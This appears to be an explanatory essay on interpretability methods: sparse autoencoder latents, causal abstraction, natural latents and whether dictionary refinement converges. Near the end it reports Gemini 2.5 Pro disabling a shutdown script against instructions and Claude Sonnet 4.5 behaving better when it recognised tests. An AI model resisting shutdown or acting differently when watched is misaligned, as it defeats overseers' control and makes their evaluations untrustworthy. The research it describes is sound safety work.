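In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks arrange information. They point out that the h₃ direction, which Makelov and colleagues treat as correct in the tiny network, can fail the same test. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

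That calculation depends on the vector's length. If the vector is scaled back to length one, as in the original experiments, patching gives the full 5. But the mixed direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and whatever remains after the removal must point along it. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in such a small network. It is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP's output has 768 numbers. Makelov and colleagues also concede that changing coordinates would swap the two directions' roles in the tiny network. Their case for calling the MLP direction illusory relies on the boundaries between a real model's components.

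Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The model gets 91.6% of the answers right and the direction flips 4.2% of them, which they read as a failure to find anything. The measured "effect" can also be large when behaviour doesn't change. A fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as an effect of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a large shift from a single component matters, because several components often contribute to one signal.

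The reply also criticises an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. Training may have produced a direction that only returns the other fact's answer. The experiment on names is less open to this criticism because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

The teams disagree less than their wording suggests. Neither thinks the MLP direction is how the model normally tracks the order of names, and both found a much better candidate in the residual stream. The lesson for latents is that a shift in the expected direction should also be large enough to change answers, and should survive the removal of any part that later layers can't read.

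### Maps that fit any algorithm

A model may not represent every concept as a direction, so researchers have reason to try more flexible methods. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong with such methods. It studies causal abstraction, the approach behind the earlier test of whether a model "carries the one" in addition. In this paper, the proposed algorithm might be "work out the order of the names, then choose one".

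The search for its variables uses an invertible map φ, which converts an activation x into new numbers, some of them reserved for the proposed variable. To test the map, one copies those numbers from another input and converts back:

x′ = φ⁻¹(z), where z is φ(x) with the variable's numbers taken from the other input

As in the earlier test, the score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer. DAS restricts φ to rotations, which suits variables that lie along directions.

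Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm can be made to fit any network that solves the task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer's activation uniquely identifies the input, that every possible output can be produced by some activation in each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Intuitively, φ can work like a lookup table. Because an activation identifies its input, φ can be chosen so that every swap results in an activation that produces the desired answer.

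Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. With a neural network as φ, they reached 100% on the task with two names even when the language model had random weights. Pythia-410M, the largest model they used, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps followed the model's ability more closely, although they sometimes scored higher than the model did.

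A suitable map φ may exist without being learnable. In a simpler task with a small network, one proposed algorithm never scored above about 55% when φ was trained on 1.28 million examples. With only 1,000 examples, φ could fit its training data almost perfectly. The theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, which suggests testing φ on data it wasn't trained on.

Sutter and colleagues trained the map φ on one set of names and tested it on another. The random network no longer fitted the algorithm, even with a complex φ. On the trained Pythia-410M, a complex φ still scored perfectly and a linear φ scored reasonably high. This is the clearest evidence in their paper of a difference between finding a variable in the network and creating one with φ, though it comes from one task and one model.

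Another defence is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case where a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. But the restriction isn't enough by itself, because *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the proposed variable. In one case, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. This doesn't prove that the model lacks a proper variable for number, since it may store one non-linearly.

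*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without this agreement showing where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables also requires assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables.

Researchers usually train an SAE's dictionary before they choose an algorithm to test, so they can choose among its latents but can't adjust one to fit the algorithm. Success with a single latent picked in advance is therefore stronger evidence of the model's own concept than success with a map trained for the purpose. This advantage shrinks when a trained mask can combine hundreds of latents, and partly random dictionaries have scored well on a test of that kind.

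### Latents that keep splitting

A latent that passes all these tests may still reflect just one of several equally good ways to divide up the same information. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further.

One test of completeness added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had supplied new information. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicated it. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so the test sorted latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE half that size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

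The second-level SAE that split "Einstein" into simpler parts was trained to see whether latents could be broken down. It represented 49,152 decoder directions using 2,304 units, with about four active for each direction. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the second-level one.

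"Einstein" may still be more than its parts, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Some parts also look more like associations than components. For example, the latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The model's behaviour could show where to stop splitting latents. In the invented example, later layers treated "A and B" and "A without B" alike, so splitting A into these two latents served no purpose for that output. For "Einstein", one could replace the latent's direction with the sum of its parts and check whether the model still connects him with relativity. If it doesn't, the model uses the whole as well as the parts. The answer might differ for another output, so this rule gives a suitable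 level of detail for each use but not a final list of features.

Another response is to keep several levels at once. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) propose requirements for this. For example, a "tennis" latent should be active whenever a "tennis racket" latent is. They found that full or partial absorption often undermines such hierarchies in SAEs trained on images.

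### Combining detection, intervention and transfer

Detection, intervention and transfer to new data rule out different wrong candidates for the model's concept. Suppose facts A and B are always both true or both false in a detector's training data. Latents for A, for B and for "A and B" will all detect A perfectly. On new data where the facts are independent and each is true half the time, the latent for A still scores 100%, but "A and B" falls to 75% and B to 50%. Transfer therefore rules out two candidates that could not be ruled out with the original data.

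Detecting a concept doesn't show that the model uses it. Showing that requires an intervention. Latents that detect well often steer badly, so an intervention test can rule out many of the remaining candidates. Researchers should also test the intervention on new data, since a flexible map can work on familiar names and fail on unfamiliar ones. The most demanding test therefore requires a latent chosen in advance to detect the concept in data from a new source, and requires intervening on that latent to change the answers there as predicted, without changing answers that shouldn't depend on the concept.

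A misleading direction can still pass a transfer test. The MLP direction in GPT-2 Small had its 46.7% effect on sentences with new names and templates. The signs that it was misleading were the small number of flipped answers and its reliance on a disconnected part. If a candidate passes the combined test, it is worth repeating the intervention with any disconnected part removed, and on a copy of the network with random weights.

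Even then, two latents from dictionary 2 can replace one from dictionary 1. Together, "A and B" and "A without B" detect A perfectly on any data, and zeroing both always removes it. If another part of the model used B, zeroing both latents would disrupt that part, which would favour dictionary 1. But a user of dictionary 2 could avoid this by replacing "A and B" with "B without A", which would remove A and leave B in place. The tests can show that the model uses A, but not whether A should count as one unit or two.

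## Whether refining features by usefulness would converge

Even a strict test of one latent can leave open whether the model uses one concept or two. But researchers don't stop after one test. They train new dictionaries, score them, keep the better ones and try again. After enough rounds, the surviving dictionaries might list the concepts the model really uses, even though nobody could define a feature at the start. As premises, the argument is:

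1. The model has determinate concepts, so there is a right answer.
2. Dictionaries closer to those concepts do better across varied tasks.
3. Task scores can show which of two dictionaries does better.
4. Researchers keep the dictionaries that score better and build on them.

The argument also assumes that a series of improvements can reach the right answer. If every small change makes a dictionary worse, researchers may settle on it even though a very different one would be better.

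### Whether there is a right answer

The case for there being a right set of features to converge on is that networks seem to have their own structure, which researchers discover rather than impose. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites the success of merging and grafting parts of different networks as a sign that separately trained networks arrive at similar internal representations. This similarity may arise because the networks learn from much the same human text and images. Even so, each network could have determinate concepts, which is enough for the argument.

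Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's basic units are its own neurons, and that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. By comparison, GPT-4 had explained only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons well. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, similarly describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to explain concisely.

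If they are right, researchers could study neurons directly and would hardly need dictionaries to converge. But Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". A neuron that people can describe might also be only part of a concept that the model spreads over many neurons.

Even if a model does represent information, there may be no single correct way to decompose it into features. Several decompositions might be equally good, just as a map works equally well with axes that run north and east or axes that run diagonally. Smith and colleagues doubt that "true concepts" exist, which is compatible with this possibility. Refinement could still converge in that case, but the features it converged on would depend on the tasks.

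A model might also have determinate concepts that no SAE can list. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that people often assume, without noticing, that an activation is the sum of all its features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Being able to read each feature off the activation doesn't imply this. Suppose a model uses fact A, fact B and how many of them are true, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). When both facts are true, the activation is (1, 1), and its dot products with the directions give the right values: 1, 1 and 2. But multiplying each direction by its value and adding the results gives (3, 3). An SAE that has to rebuild (1, 1) must therefore leave out or distort something the model uses.

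The preference for sparsity can cause a similar problem. Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these dense latents came from flaws in training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that they often reflect meaningful representations in the model. Discarding them to make a dictionary sparser could therefore make it match the model's concepts less well, even before anyone tests it on a task.

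### Whether closer dictionaries do better

The weakest premise seems to be that dictionaries closer to the true features do better across varied tasks. It has some support from artificial data, where dictionaries that recovered more of the true features tended to score higher on probing. But a perfect dictionary scored lower than some trained SAEs on SCR, which tests how well an unwanted cue can be removed.

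The bigger problem is that the result depends on which tasks researchers count as varied. In the example with two facts, the dictionary that matched the model did better at detecting A but worse at detecting "A and B". A suite with many tasks about combinations would therefore favour the wrong dictionary, even if researchers scored every task accurately. Tasks that involve interventions help, but even the best set of tasks might only narrow the candidates to a family of dictionaries.

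Today's scores also often fail to show which of two similar dictionaries is better, but this is easier to fix. Chanin describes SAE research as a loop in which later work builds on whichever variant scored best. Small gains add up if the scores are reliable, but otherwise researchers put effort into changes that only look better and miss real improvements.

A rough calculation shows how much noise can cost. On one SAE, scores for TPP, the test of whether an ablation harms only the intended probe, had a standard deviation of 0.021 between runs. Suppose half of all new designs truly raise this score by 0.01, the other half lower it by 0.01, and researchers keep a new design whenever it wins a single comparison. If the noise follows a bell curve, the better design wins about 63% of the time, so

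average gain per comparison = ½ (0.63 × 0.01) − ½ (0.37 × 0.01) = 0.0013

A test without noise would give a gain of 0.005. Noise slows progress by a factor of about four here but doesn't reverse it, and averaging 16 runs of each design would bring the gain back up to about 0.004. If the test rewards the wrong thing, though, averaging only makes researchers more confident in the wrong choice.

### What researchers keep

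Researchers who select for usefulness can choose any method, and dictionaries have often done worse than the alternatives. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind notes that SAEs did not beat the steering vector at this. Researchers selecting for usefulness would therefore keep the vector, but it is one direction made for one purpose and brings them no closer to a full list of concepts. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried in audits produce text rather than a list of directions.

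People also select dictionaries that take less compute to train. Smith and colleagues suggest that if the aim is no longer to find canonical units, somewhat worse SAEs may be worth accepting when they take much less compute. This makes sense for users, but it is a reason to expect the most popular dictionary to differ from the one that most closely matches the model.

So researchers do tend to keep what is useful, but the argument holds only if they keep improving dictionaries in particular, for long enough to get close to the model's concepts.

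### How to check for convergence

Convergence is a trend, so nobody can establish it from one generation of SAEs. But researchers could look for several signs of it.

If refinement converges, rankings on old tasks should become better at predicting rankings on new ones. Rankings of similar SAEs currently hardly agree across metrics. But as dictionaries converge, the differences between them shrink and noise has more effect on their ranking, so agreement could fall *because* the dictionaries were converging. To avoid this, researchers could include the same older dictionaries in every comparison.

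Methods built for different uses should also arrive at the same directions. There is little good evidence on this. The blog post *The Story So Far* says that teams mapping the same AI reported different results, but it is a short popular account, and earlier experiments on retrained SAEs were mixed. Any such comparison needs a chance baseline, because a large dictionary will contain something fairly close to any direction. Among M random directions in n dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine somewhat below

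√(2 ln M / n)

For 16,000 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, this is about 0.09, so a match of 0.5 would be well above chance. But real activations vary much more in some directions than others, so a fair control would draw random directions with the same pattern of variation.

Disagreement between directions wouldn't always count against convergence. In the earlier example where the length of a text disturbed the activation, the best detector had a cosine of only 0.71 with the direction the concept added, even though each direction was correct for its purpose. A fairer test would compare directions that estimate the same thing, such as an SAE's decoder directions and differences in means.

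Finally, improvements to dictionaries should close the gap to supervised baselines. The share of the gap that a new SAE closes is

share closed = (new SAE − old SAE) / (baseline − old SAE)

In the harmful-intent experiment, training the SAE on chat data closed about half of its gap with the supervised probe, but then progress stalled. If each generation had closed half of the remaining gap, only an eighth would have been left after three. Smith and colleagues also tried resetting some of the latents to learn something new and adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training data, but neither made a significant difference. One team's attempt with one kind of SAE doesn't rule out later progress. But a supervised probe can blend many features, so a dictionary that performs as well as the probe has become more useful without necessarily matching the model.

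### Human concepts and overfitting

People wrote the tasks, so if the scores do keep rising, the dictionaries may be getting closer to human concepts such as "medical" or "nurse", whether or not the model computes with those concepts. The dictionaries may instead be getting better at only one benchmark.

To distinguish these cases, researchers could plant an odd concept in a model that no task-writer would think of. For example, they could train it to answer differently whenever a text contains both a colour and an odd number of commas. They would then check whether newer kinds of dictionary recover this concept better than older ones. The table shows what to expect over successive generations:

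| What the dictionaries are approaching | Scores on the original tasks | Scores on new tasks about human concepts | Recovery of the planted concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's concepts | Rise | Rise | Rises |
| Human concepts | Rise | Rise | Stays flat |
| Quirks of the benchmark | Rise | Stay flat | Stays flat |

This is idealised, since better training might improve everything a little. The concepts in a model trained on human text may also be largely the same as human concepts, and then the distinction matters less. It would matter most for concepts people don't have, such as unknown chemistry in a protein-folding system.

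Overfitting a benchmark is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), John Wentworth, one of the researchers behind natural latents, gives the example of a Soviet nail factory. It makes huge numbers of useless thumbtacks when planners judge it by the number of nails, and big useless lumps of metal when they judge it by weight.

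Wentworth stresses that an approximate measure isn't a problem if it is approximately right everywhere. Let Q(D) be the quality someone cares about in a dictionary D, and let the score S(D) always be within ε of it. If D₁ has the best score and D₂ has the best quality, then

Q(D₁) ≥ S(D₁) − ε ≥ S(D₂) − ε ≥ Q(D₂) − 2ε

With an ε of 0.02, choosing by score loses at most 0.04 in quality. The factory goes wrong because counting nails is a reasonable measure for ordinary factories but a terrible one for a factory that makes thumbtacks. Similarly, a probing score might work for ordinary SAEs but fail for a design tuned to raise it. A correlation measured on existing SAEs therefore gives little assurance about the SAEs people will build once they start optimising for the score.

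The bound also applies only to quality. Two very different dictionaries can both be within 2ε of the best, so a good measure of usefulness doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring dictionary resembles the model.

### Doing without convergence

Pragmatists think interpretability can be useful even if this refinement doesn't converge. In its 2025 statement, Google DeepMind says the field's practical successes came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models". The team tries the simplest methods first, and changes the task if success on it no longer reflects progress toward the real goal.

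One of its examples needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was treating the maths task and the shutdown as conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so a list of its features would have added little.

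That method depends on models writing down their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without doing so. This makes looking inside models more urgent, yet Anthropic's team now focuses less on its former main aim of breaking networks into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating why models misbehave. Lindsey justifies the change by practical, near-term needs, so it is only weak evidence about whether dictionaries would eventually converge.

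A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that planning for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another objection, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that judging interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals favors work that passes that test, which may not be the work that produces understanding.

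Google DeepMind accepts part of this. Its team members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but agree that some people should do it. The team expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway because they enjoy it, and would rather the next researcher moved towards practical tasks. It also says that a task can test understanding directly, for example by checking a prediction that follows from an explanation. Such tasks resolve the worry about survival only if researchers choose enough of them.

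### Natural latents as a rival standard

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth argues that researchers don't get to choose a model's units. People picked neurons, directions and parts of weight matrices because they are simple to measure, and polysemanticity is a sign that they chose poorly. He would start with a definition that still works however hard people optimise for it.

His model for this comes from information theory. To stop a device from leaking a secret by radio, engineers have to do more than make the signal uncorrelated with the secret. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device broadcasts the square of the secret, the correlation is zero, but anyone listening learns whether the secret is 0. The mutual information, which measures everything one variable reveals about another, is about 0.92 bits. If engineers reduce the mutual information to zero, nobody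 can learn anything about the secret from the signal, however clever they are.

Usefulness has no such zero, so a dictionary can do well on every task tried so far without anyone knowing whether something is missing. This matters a lot to someone who wants to claim that a model has no hidden goal, but hardly at all to someone who is looking for one flaw and can stop after finding it.

The proposal from Wentworth and Lorell is the natural latent. Here "latent" has its older statistical meaning, a hidden variable in someone's model of the world, and not a unit of an SAE. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that anyone can observe. A hidden variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

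mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Mediation means that once you know Λ, knowing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂ any better. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ almost exactly from either part alone, since H measures the uncertainty that remains. For a biased die, X₁ could be the first 100 rolls and X₂ the next 100. The bias explains everything the two batches have in common, and you can get a reasonable estimate of it from either batch.

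Suppose a second observer makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explains them with different hidden variables. If these also satisfy mediation, they must contain Λ, at least approximately, because Λ can be determined from either X₁ or X₂, and anything the two share has to pass through whatever makes them independent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The other observer could use X₁ or X₂ itself as the hidden variable, since knowing either one makes the two independent. A concept that can be translated to every possible observer must therefore be determinable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

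*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to a neural network that predicts the rolls just as well as a person who thinks in terms of bias. If some of the network's activations satisfy mediation, they encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If either batch is enough to estimate those activations, the bias contains everything they encode. When both conditions hold, the network and the person have the same concept up to relabelling, and nobody needs to test the concept on a list of tasks.

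The guarantee covers the information but not its format. John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) says that natural latents reveal much less about how to represent information than about which information matters. The two dictionaries for A and B carry the same information, so a guarantee about the whole set can't distinguish between them. Looking at different parts of the world can sometimes distinguish them. Suppose each of a text's first two paragraphs reveals A, each of its last two reveals B, and the paragraphs in each pair share nothing else. Then A is natural over the first pair and B is natural over the last pair, but "A and B" is natural over neither because no single paragraph reveals it.

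Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared fact and are independent once you know it. The theorem also requires both observers to agree on their predictions and on how to divide up what they observe. The theorem may therefore not cover a crude shortcut that makes a model's predictions differ from a person's, which is what someone debugging the model would want to find. One reader of Wentworth's update objected that concepts such as "love" and "humor" may depend on how a particular mind works, and so may not be natural for an AI. Wentworth and Lorell expect everyday concepts such as cars and trees to need more complicated structures built from several natural latents.

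The sides disagree about what iteration can achieve without theory. Wentworth thinks engineering mostly works well where the theoretical foundations are already fairly solid, and that trial and error tends to fail unless theory has narrowed the search. Google DeepMind replies that it would welcome any method, however ambitious or complex, that verifiably works on an important task. Natural latents have not yet met that standard. They clearly define success, but SAE researchers can't yet use them to decide which latents to keep.

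### Theorems about unique dictionaries

Identifiability theorems are attempts to define the right dictionary. They state conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data, so a researcher who finds a perfect fit has found the right one.

Reconstruction alone can't single out a dictionary. If D holds the directions and h their values, then any invertible matrix R gives another exact reconstruction of the same activation:

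x = D h = (D R)(R⁻¹ h)

Sparsity can distinguish the true dictionary from its rotations. If the true values are (1, 0) and R is a rotation by 45 degrees, the new values are about (0.71, −0.71), so two directions are active where one was enough. Over many varied activations, the true dictionary needs fewer active directions than its rotations do. Peng and colleagues develop this idea in a theorem about dictionaries with more directions than dimensions.

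If the theorem's conditions held in a real model, researchers could tell when to stop by checking reconstruction and sparsity, without assuming that closer dictionaries are more useful. But features that imply each other, as in absorption, break those conditions. Researchers would also still have to justify the dictionary's size, because the theorem doesn't rule out larger ones, such as the wrong dictionary in the two-fact example, which has three latents instead of two.

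### Tasks and explanations together

Some researchers rely on neither tasks nor definitions alone. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team at Anthropic usually explores a model freely until the team understands what is going on, and finds objective tasks most useful as a final check. Smith and colleagues recommend improving SAEs by finding the cause of a known fault, changing the training to fix it, and checking that the fault has shrunk.

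Research on absorption followed roughly this course. Researchers discovered the problem through poor scores on a first-letter task, then proved its cause, and then turned to Matryoshka training. They could not have worked out how to fix the problem from the scores alone.
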